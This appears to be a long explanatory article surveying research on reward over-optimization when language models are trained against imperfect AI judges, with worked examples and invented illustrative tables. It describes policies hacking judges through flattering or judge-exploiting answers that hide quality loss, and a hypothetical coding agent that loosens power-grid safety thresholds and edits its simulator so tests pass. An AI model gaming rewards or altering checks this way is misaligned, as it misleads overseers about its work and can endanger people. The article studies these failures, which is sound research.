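# Does optimizing against imperfect AI judges degrade gracefully in practice?

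## What would graceful degradation look like when a model is trained against an AI judge?

Large language models get most of their knowledge from predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then put them through post-training, further stages that turn a text predictor into something people can use. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics or programming, a simple program can do the scoring by checking an answer key or running tests. Nobody has such a checker for essays or medical advice, so the score has to come from a judgement. Human judgement is slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. Training on a model's preferences or scores instead of people's is called reinforcement learning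 from AI feedback (RLAIF), after the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

AI judges make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever they score highly, including answers they overrate. A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually under stress and keeps working, instead of failing all at once. Here the stress is training, because optimizing harder against an imperfect score can make the score's errors matter more. Whether the answers get slightly worse or fail completely depends on the details of the training run.

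### One round of training

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, so sampling from it twice usually gives two different answers. Given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue," the policy writes several explanations. The training judge, the model whose scores serve as the reward, scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make explanations like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drew eight answers per prompt, had a judge score them from 0 to 9, and ran the update up to 1,200 times, which took about 120 hours.

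Their algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO adjusts each answer's score by subtracting the average score of all the answers to the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose four explanations of the blue sky score 7, 5, 5 and 3. The average is 5 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the first answer gets +1.4, the middle two get 0 and the last gets −1.4. The update makes the first more likely and the last less likely. If the judge gave the 7 to an explanation that was charming but wrong, the update would still make explanations like it more likely, because the calculation doesn't check whether a score is deserved.

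### Where the score comes from

A training judge can be a learned reward model, a prompted language model, or a model applying a rubric.

A learned reward model is a language model that scores an answer with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or a stronger model has picked the better one. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer would be picked. If one explanation of why the sky is blue scores 2 and another scores 1, the predicted chance that the first would be picked is about 73%.

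Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school math problems, using language models prompted to act as judges. The prompt contained the problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution's final answer was right, yes or no. The reward rose with the weight the judge put on "Yes" relative to "No".

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labelled each Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the share of the total weight that the answer earns. For a prompt asking why the sky is blue, a rubric might give 5 points for saying that sunlight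 contains all colours, 3 for saying that air scatters blue light most, and −2 for unexplained jargon. An answer that makes the first point but omits the second earns 5 points, plus 2 for avoiding jargon, out of a possible 10, so its reward is 0.7.

Any training judge produces a proxy score, a stand-in for true quality, which can't be measured directly. To estimate how far the proxy score differs from true quality, experimenters usually add a reference judge, a stronger judge that plays no part in the reward and only measures the results. The score it gives is the reference score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the experiment that most later work imitates, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the reference judge because enough human labels would have cost too much. They called it the "gold" model, a name still in use, although a reference judge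 also makes errors. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three leading models from different companies, which they describe as "not ground truth". The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

### How hard training pushes

Optimization pressure is how strongly a method selects for a high proxy score. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes n answers, and the user keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger n means more pressure.

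Optimization pressure moves the distribution of answers away from where it started. Researchers usually measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. It is zero when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the old one. If the starting policy chose between two explanations with equal probability and the trained policy chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand tries has moved 6.9 nats. For best-of-n, the formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of sixteen answers moves the distribution about 1.8 nats.

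Many training runs penalize the policy for this movement. With a KL penalty, the algorithm maximizes the proxy score minus a coefficient times the divergence. At a coefficient of 0.05, a policy that scores 0.80 after moving 4 nats has a net score of 0.60, which beats the 0.50 of a policy that scores 0.90 after moving 8 nats. The *DeepSeekMath* run used a coefficient of 0.04, while Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it did not improve performance in their runs.

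Training needs a brake because a judge's accuracy depends on which answers it has to judge. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of ordinary answers. Some answers rank at the top because they are good, and others because the judge overrates them. Keeping the top answers therefore collects the overrated ones, and each round of training makes the next batch more like them. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns, accuracy on a benchmark of fixed answers may therefore mislead once the policy's answers differ from those in the benchmark. In Wang's tests on the smaller of two policies, one judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start of training and 47% after a little over 100 updates, while a weaker judge went from 27% to 86%. The stronger of two rubric judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested agreed with their panel on 92% of criteria before training, yet the panel unanimously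 rejected between 15% and 28% of the criteria for which the policy newly earned credit during training. These percentages count different things, so they don't measure a fall from 92%, but they do show errors gathering where the reward was rising. Judges don't always fail this way, since *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports one whose average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy as the policy changed.

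### Four ways a run can go

The tables below show four ways true quality might change as the proxy score rises. All the figures are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, and ratings from careful human readers stand in for true quality. The proxy scores are the same in all four runs, so a developer who watched only the training judge could not tell the runs apart.

In a plateau, true quality stops improving and stays where it is while the proxy score goes on rising.

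| Plateau (invented) | Proxy score | Reference score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| End | 8.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

If degradation were graceful, the later training would be wasted but would do no damage. Something close to this happened to the larger of Wang's two policies under the strongest of the main judges. The share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%, while the share that was correct began and ended at 61%. The same recipe with the answer key as the reward raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so training against the judge still missed a possible improvement.

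In a slow decline, quality passes a peak and then gives back its gains little by little.

| Slow decline (invented) | Proxy score | Reference score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| End | 8.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with a weak judge. The policy's score on an outside medical benchmark peaked at update 200, and by update 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

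A sharp collapse wipes out the whole gain, and usually more, over a short stretch of training.

| Sharp collapse (invented) | Proxy score | Reference score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| End | 8.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

When trained against one of the weakest judges, Wang's smaller policy went from solving 33% of the test problems to solving 2% within 150 updates. By then, the judge was accepting nearly every answer.

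A hidden failure is a loss of quality that neither the training judge nor the usual evaluation detects.

| Hidden failure (invented) | Proxy score | Reference score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| End | 8.5 | 8.0 | 3.8 |

This case differs from the others in how visible the loss is, whether the loss is slow or sudden. Judged by its scores, the run looks better than any of the others. Liu and colleagues saw this in some of their policies, which scored well with the reference judge and on a public benchmark graded by another model. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies were exploiting weaknesses in the judges.

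The literature uses "over-optimization" for the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. In these tables, that is the second half of the slow decline and of the collapse, but not the plateau. It uses "reward hacking" for raising the proxy score by exploiting its errors or omissions instead of doing the task better, which can also happen during a plateau if the extra points come from the judge's mistakes.

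### What "graceful" leaves open

To call a decline graceful is to say that a lot of pressure costs little quality, and both halves of that need pinning down.

How gradual a decline in quality looks depends on how optimization pressure is measured. Going from the best of 1,000 answers to the best of 60,000 takes sixty times as much sampling but adds only about four nats of KL divergence, so a loss of quality over that range looks gradual when plotted against samples and steep when plotted against divergence. For reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. A policy that loses a fixed amount of quality per nat therefore declines in a straight line when plotted against divergence, but ever faster when plotted against updates. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than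 best-of-n for the same progress, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

Whether a run counts as a regression or a success can depend on the baseline. In the invented slow decline, the final policy is 0.4 points below the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training) but 0.7 points above the untrained model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the untrained model as the baseline. Under its definition, which is narrower than the usual one, reward hacking has occurred only if optimizing the proxy leaves true quality below that of the starting policy. This definition avoids counting merely mediocre results as hacking, but a run can lose most of its gains and still pass. The best checkpoint is a more demanding baseline, and it matters most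 to a developer who cannot tell which checkpoint is best. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the proxy score peaked at or very near the end of training, so a developer could not have told from it that the runs with weak judges had reached their best policy much earlier.

### Theory against practice

Formal models predict that enough optimization against a flawed score can ruin what the score was meant to measure, and this worry has shaped how people train models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a consensus that a trained policy should stay within a fixed KL budget, because beyond some point performance can "plateau or degrade". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls the reward "at best a proxy objective, requiring regularization", meaning a restraint such as the KL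 penalty.

Yet the same textbook treats RLHF and its relatives as core stages of building a language model. According to Liu and colleagues, training on human or AI feedback remains the predominant approach where nobody can check the answers directly. If collapse were the normal result, developers should have noticed by now. Perhaps ordinary training runs stop well short of the optimization pressure at which theory predicts collapse, or perhaps developers' evaluations miss some of the damage.

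## Why does theory predict collapse, and what does it assume?

The simplest model of a flawed judge predicts no collapse. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both quality and error follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality and error then contribute equally, on average, to a high score, so an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and an answer with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3. As the proxy score rises, the judge overrates answers by more on average, but their expected quality still rises.

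A less accurate judge slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. If the error has four times the variance of quality, quality accounts for a fifth of a high score, so a score of 4 implies an expected quality of 0.8.

Quality also rises smoothly in training with a KL penalty. If quality and the judge's error have equal variances, the policy that best trades proxy score against divergence gains √K standard deviations of quality for K nats, which is one after 1 nat, two after 4 and three after 9. With a perfect judge, the gain would be √(2K), or about 2.8 standard deviations after 4 nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than √(2K) when quality is Gaussian. The judge's errors therefore remove about 30% of the possible improvement at every K, but they never turn it into a loss.

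This result holds only if very large errors are extremely rare and errors are independent of quality. If either condition fails, collapse becomes possible.

### Enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when a judge's errors have a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

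Their central theorem applies when proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy and have a finite average. For any target average score, however high, and any limit on divergence from the starting policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proof doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality. For language models, it requires only that the score depends on the finished answer.

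Suppose, for example, that the starting policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A second policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy, raises the average score by at least 10 and diverges from the starting policy by only 0.15 nats. A third policy that produces answers scoring above a million needs just one in 100,000 for the same gain, and diverges by 0.0003 nats. If the chance of scoring above t were e^−t, which is not heavy-tailed, either policy would diverge by about 10 nats.

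A KL penalty can't prevent this collapse, whatever its coefficient, because a policy can get an enormous proxy score while barely diverging from the starting policy.

Average quality returns to its baseline instead of falling without limit because the new policy answers as the old one did in all but a tiny fraction of cases. The theorem guarantees only that average quality ends up no higher than it began, provided that quality itself is not heavy-tailed. It stays near the baseline if the rare answers aren't bad enough to drag down the average.

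Kwa and colleagues reach the same result with another argument, in which the policy keeps only answers whose proxy score passes a threshold. This argument does assume that error and quality are independent. As the threshold rises, answers pass because of a huge error rather than high quality, so their quality is that of an ordinary answer. The policy loses whatever it had gained at lower thresholds, so quality collapses relative to the best checkpoint but ends no lower than the untrained model's.

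Many real judges violate the theorem's main assumption because their scores have a maximum. Errors can't be enormous when a judge marks answers from 0 to 9, or when a rubric awards a share of the available points. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded score prevents this kind of failure, but they warn that capping scores is harmful where real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

Learned reward models usually have no fixed maximum, so Kwa and colleagues examined some. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama 7B chat model with an open reward model called Starling 7B, and the scores were roughly Gaussian. The results for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. But it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the original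 model to raise its average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so a worse exploit could exist.

Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both score and divergence than to find the policies in their proof. Their result is better evidence about the KL penalty than about collapse, because if the penalty can't guarantee good results, it can't be the whole reason RLHF has worked.

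### A rare exploit with a modest bonus

A maximum score doesn't make a judge safe, because an exploit can take over a policy without an enormous score. Suppose that one answer in a million fools the judge, and that the judge scores it 1 point above all the others, which are tied. Now weight every answer by exp(beta × score), where beta sets the optimization pressure. The exploit's share of the new policy is

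p·e^beta / (1 − p + p·e^beta), with p = 0.000001.

Training with a KL penalty would reach this policy if it found the exact optimum. Beta is 1 divided by the penalty's coefficient. In the table, ordinary answers have a true quality of 6 and exploits have a true quality of 0.

| Beta | KL coefficient | Exploit's share | KL divergence (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 2% | 0.2 | 5.9 |
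| 12 | 0.083 | 14% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 55% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 90% | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 0.056 | 98% | 13.5 | 0.1 |

A developer who lowered the coefficient in steps would see almost no change until about 0.1, then a collapse before reaching 0.05. The switch comes when e^beta cancels out the exploit's rarity, at a beta of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. But across the same policies, the exploit's share rises gradually and nearly linearly with KL divergence, by about 6 to 11 percentage points per nat.

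The size of the bonus matters as much as the exploit's rarity. If the judge overrated the exploit by 0.1 points instead of 1, the switch would come at a beta of 138.

Real training may never get this far, because the formula assumes that the optimizer takes every possible answer into account, while a policy can only reinforce answers it has generated. Best-of-16 sampling would produce this exploit about once in 60,000 prompts, and a run that drew 100,000 answers from the starting policy would have about a 10% chance of producing it even once. The chance is higher if milder versions of the exploit also earn a bonus, since reinforcing those can make the full version more common.

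### Errors that are related to quality

The exploit in the table lowers quality below the starting point, which heavy-tailed errors alone did not do. It can do this because the judge's error is related to quality, and the most overrated answer is also the worst.

A less extreme relation can also invalidate the Gaussian result. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that is right on average at every level of quality, but whose errors are large for middling answers and zero for excellent or terrible ones. As the score threshold rises, nearly all the answers that pass are middling ones that the judge overrated, so quality can't keep rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues measured declines in quality, even though the errors of open reward models don't look heavy-tailed.

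An invented example with three answers shows how true quality can improve and then decline. One answer is flattering but wrong, with a true quality of 3. Another is plain and correct, with a true quality of 8, and the third is gibberish, with a true quality of 0. The judge scores them 10, 9 and 0, so its only serious mistake is ranking the flattering answer slightly above the correct one. The policy starts by giving each answer equally often and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest.

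| Stage | Flattering | Correct | Gibberish | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Turn | 53% | 47% | 0% | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.0 |

At first, the policy improves on both measures, mainly by dropping gibberish. Once no gibberish remains, it can raise the proxy score further only by replacing correct answers with flattering ones.

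*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this turn geometrically. The possible mixtures of three answers form a triangle, and with more situations and actions the possible policies form a many-sided solid. The proxy score and true quality each rise fastest in one direction within that solid. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also improves true quality until the policy reaches a face of the solid. The policy then has to move along the face, and the direction that still raises the proxy score may lower true quality. In the three-answer example, the angle is 43 degrees and the turn comes at the edge of the triangle where the probability of gibberish reaches zero.

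Karwowski and colleagues then measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and settings. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always lead to a decline, even when the optimizer fully maximizes it. The 19.3% can't serve as an estimate for language models, because the researchers drew the rewards at random and the worlds had at most a few hundred states. A language model also starts from a trained policy rather than a random one, and its training may stop before it gets near the first turn.

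### How good would a judge have to be?

A more accurate judge may not remove the turn altogether. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from true quality. When policies can choose at random among their actions, as language models do, the paper proves that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as true quality does, apart from the trivial case where one of the two measures is constant. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't relax this requirement.

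The condition is so strict that even a judge that ranks every answer correctly can fail it. A corrected version of the earlier judge might give 10 to the correct answer, 9 to the flattering one and 0 to gibberish. A policy that is correct half the time and writes gibberish the other half has a true quality of 4 and a proxy score of 5. A policy that always flatters has a true quality of 3 and a proxy score of 9. The worse policy gets the higher proxy score, so the proxy is hackable.

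Yet fully optimizing this judge would produce a policy that is always correct. Hackability only means that some change of policy would raise the judge's score while lowering the true reward, which Skalse and colleagues call "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem covers every possible policy, but a training run passes through a limited series of them. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, they prove that unhackable proxies always exist that don't simply copy the true ranking, though this doesn't assure a developer that the judge in use is one of them.

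Laidlaw and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing standard with a measure of degree. They require only that proxy score and true quality have a positive correlation r on the starting policy's answers, and they derive a lower limit on the change in true quality:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. A policy can move further safely as long as the proxy score rises fast enough to offset the movement. In the three-answer example with the original judge, r is 0.73. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 1.0 point by the turn, when the actual gain is 1.7. At the end it allows a loss of up to 0.7 points, and the actual loss is almost exactly that.

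Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare answers becoming more likely, because it grows with how many times more likely an answer has become, while KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that multiple. When the one-in-a-million exploit reached a 2% share, the KL divergence was 0.2 nats, but the chi-squared divergence was about 460. A chi-squared penalty would therefore strongly discourage the exploit long before a KL penalty did.

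Optimization can also easily go beyond the range this guarantee covers. With r at 0.73 and Gaussian proxy scores, the guarantee provides for a gain of 0.25 standard deviations with best-of-8 sampling and nothing with best-of-16. But if quality and score were jointly Gaussian, best-of-16 would raise quality by about 1.3 standard deviations, so leaving the guaranteed region does not mean quality has fallen. Ordinary training runs leave it anyway, because they penalize KL divergence or nothing at all, and their developers can only estimate r by using a reference judge.

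### What the judge leaves out

Some errors are omissions, where the judge scores only part of what matters. Skalse and colleagues show with a cleaning robot that this can be harmless. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally valuable, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding the attic and bedroom never gives a worse result a higher score, but rewarding only the attic does, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

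Omissions become dangerous when the scored and unscored parts compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. An even split gives each quantity 5, for a total of 20. Putting everything into the two rewarded quantities raises their sum from 10 to 14.1, but the other two fall to zero, so the total drops from 20 to 14.1.

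Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges in such a system, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. Under further conditions, total value eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, these conditions are that gains in the rewarded attributes cannot offset the losses indefinitely, and that the unrewarded attributes can fall far enough.

Writing an answer only partly fits these assumptions. Pleasing detail may crowd out a necessary warning, especially under a length limit. But correcting a false date needs no extra words, and accuracy and clarity may improve together. An essay's quality also has a minimum, so the loss is limited even if the neglected part disappears completely. Finally, the proof assumes a fixed proxy, while developers sometimes revise their judges. In the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the objective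 can keep gaining.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a less formal version for language models, called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A judge reduces many things people care about to one score, so a sound proof and a convincing fake may get the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. According to the survey, the result in large models rarely looks like total failure at the task, because the policy learns to look good under evaluation. If so, the failure is typically hidden. The hypothesis organizes past findings but doesn't predict how much quality a given run would lose.

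### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most drastic prediction. It studies objectives that score outcomes, whatever actions led to them. In one example, a coding agent manages the software of a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would have done little harm, because it couldn't have got its changes accepted.

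The proof behind this example concerns how much information the designer must give the agent before it acts. The agent has to know enough about what people want to recognize a good outcome. Nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to cover a long list of alternatives rather than one good example.

Suppose, in the paper's simplest case, that one outcome in a thousand is safe and that any particular outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million. For the outcome to be safe at least half the time, the objective must contain about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, of information about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic cases require far more. Describing one future of a software system could take terabytes, and the objective might need to list millions or billions of such futures.

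The requirement is so large partly because the main theorem assumes that learning the values of some outcomes reveals nothing about the values of others. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the requirement stays large if a whole group is no easier to reach than its members. Language-model judges may generalize much more broadly than across such groups. For example, a judge that has learned to mark down false claims can do so on a subject where nobody has labelled any answers.

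The theorem also assumes an agent far more capable than the policies in ordinary post-training. That agent knows its environment completely and finds the exact maximum of the proxy. A policy trained to write essays over a few hundred updates does neither, and it produces text that someone can discard. The gap is narrower for agents that run software over long periods, whose actions can change what they can do later.

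Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information the objective is allowed to carry, some objective within that limit, combined with some strength of KL penalty, does better than acting without any information. The proof needs only the mild condition that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. The result applies to a well-chosen objective and the right amount of optimization pressure, and a developer can't use it to work out how hard to optimize against an existing judge.

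## Do the measured curves flatten, decline slowly or fall sharply?

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four curve shapes that earlier theoretical analysis found possible for methods like best-of-n. As optimization pressure grows, quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Only experiments can show which of these shapes occur with real judges, and Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022.

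### A large judge in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and used each as a training judge. Since the reference judge had also supplied the labels, any gap between its scores and a small judge's scores came from what the small judge had not learned.

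Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized them with best-of-n, choosing from up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats), and with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Under both methods, the reference score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

That pattern is an average over many prompts, and single prompts are messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter training judge scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers and a muddled description of a tornado highest among a hundred. It gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the reference judge gave them −0.34 and 0.48. Among 30,000 answers, the training judge scored one about potholes highest, and the reference judge also made an odd choice by rating it slightly above the sponge.

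### The peak and the loss beyond it

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the averages well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in reference score over the starting policy. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the judge and the optimization method.

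The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βe^(α/β − 1).

If c is the policy's distance d divided by its distance at the peak, the formulas give the gain, as a fraction of its maximum, as c(2 − c) for best-of-n and c(1 − ln c) for reinforcement learning. The coefficients cancel out, so a better judge stretches and raises the curve but doesn't change its proportions.

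| KL divergence, relative to the peak | c | Gain left, best-of-n | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 1.4 | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 2 | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times | 3 | −300% | −30% |

Both curves are nearly flat around the peak, so overshooting it slightly does little harm. At twice the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning have each lost less than a fifth of their gain. At four times the peak's divergence, best-of-n has lost all of its gain and reinforcement learning has lost 39%.

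The risk in practice depends on how much more optimization it takes to quadruple the divergence. Suppose best-of-n peaks at 32 samples, which is 2.5 nats. Doubling the divergence takes about 400 samples and quadrupling it takes about 60,000, so nobody would wipe out the gain by accident. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, about twice as many updates are enough to quadruple the divergence. If a run reached its best policy at update 500, an inattentive developer could easily let it continue to update 1,000, where the formula gives a gain 39% below the maximum, or to around update 1,360, where it gives no gain over the starting policy.

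The percentages in the table are extrapolations from fitted curves. For any judge that peaks above 2.5 nats, reaching four times the peak's divergence would take more than the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues tried. Their best-of-n formula has a good record within that range, because they chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples and only then tested it on larger numbers. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. It can't hold near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, and they preferred it to one with a finite slope largely because it extrapolated better. Both formulas also predict losses that grow without limit, which is impossible for any measure of quality that has a minimum.

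Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and they expected that the trends might break down for policies that could.

They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the judge was trained on, since independent Gaussian noise in its scores can't reverse an improvement. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a judge may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

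### What moves the peak

Larger judges did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with judge size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, and only β fell as judges grew. A small fall in β has a large effect because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. For example, with invented coefficients where α/β = 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Cutting β by a fifth moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises the maximum gain by about a third.

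More training data for the judge also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons clearly improved the reference score, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The more capable policy therefore doesn't seem to have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. This comparison covers only two sizes, so the result may not generalize.

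A developer can also replace the judge partway through. Suppose the developer stops training at the peak, trains a new judge on comparisons of the policy's current answers, and then resumes. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for repeated training that assumes α and β stay the same from stage to stage, meaning that each new judge is as good for its stage as the first judge was for the first. Under that formula, the second stage gains as much as the first, so at twice the original distance the policy has 200% of the single-judge maximum, compared with 61% if the original judge is kept. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated training in a simulation with a reference judge. Over-optimization shrank from one iteration to the next without disappearing, but the improvements began to level off after three iterations instead of continuing to add up as the formula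 suggests.

### The same hump without a separate judge

Some methods train without a judge. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers that people have already compared and trains the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A coefficient controls how far the policy can drift from the original model. Since no judge scores new answers during training, one might expect over-optimization to disappear.

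Performance didn't degrade gracefully when Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of the coefficient that limits drift. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the policies' win rate rose and then fell. With the setting that allowed the most drift, the policies performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

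The severity varied a lot. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparison data that many different policies fit equally well. Their smallest example has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that splits evenly between A and B fits these data perfectly, but so does one that always gives C, which nobody has rated. With real prompts, almost every possible answer is unrated, and training can shift probability onto such answers without worsening the fit.

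The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, had about the same error. When the curves are extrapolated to four times the divergence at the peak, the reinforcement-learning formula keeps 61% of the gain and the quadratic keeps none. Measurements can therefore locate a peak reasonably well without determining how steeply the curve falls afterward.

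### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons behind the judge but found no tidy law for it. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. For a judge trained on M comparisons and a policy allowed to move K nats, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The achievable gain therefore grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever of the two is smaller.

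The limit from K is the √(2K) bound that applies even to a perfect judge. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. Picking an answer outside the comparisons yields average quality, so no policy can do better than picking the best answer among those compared. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

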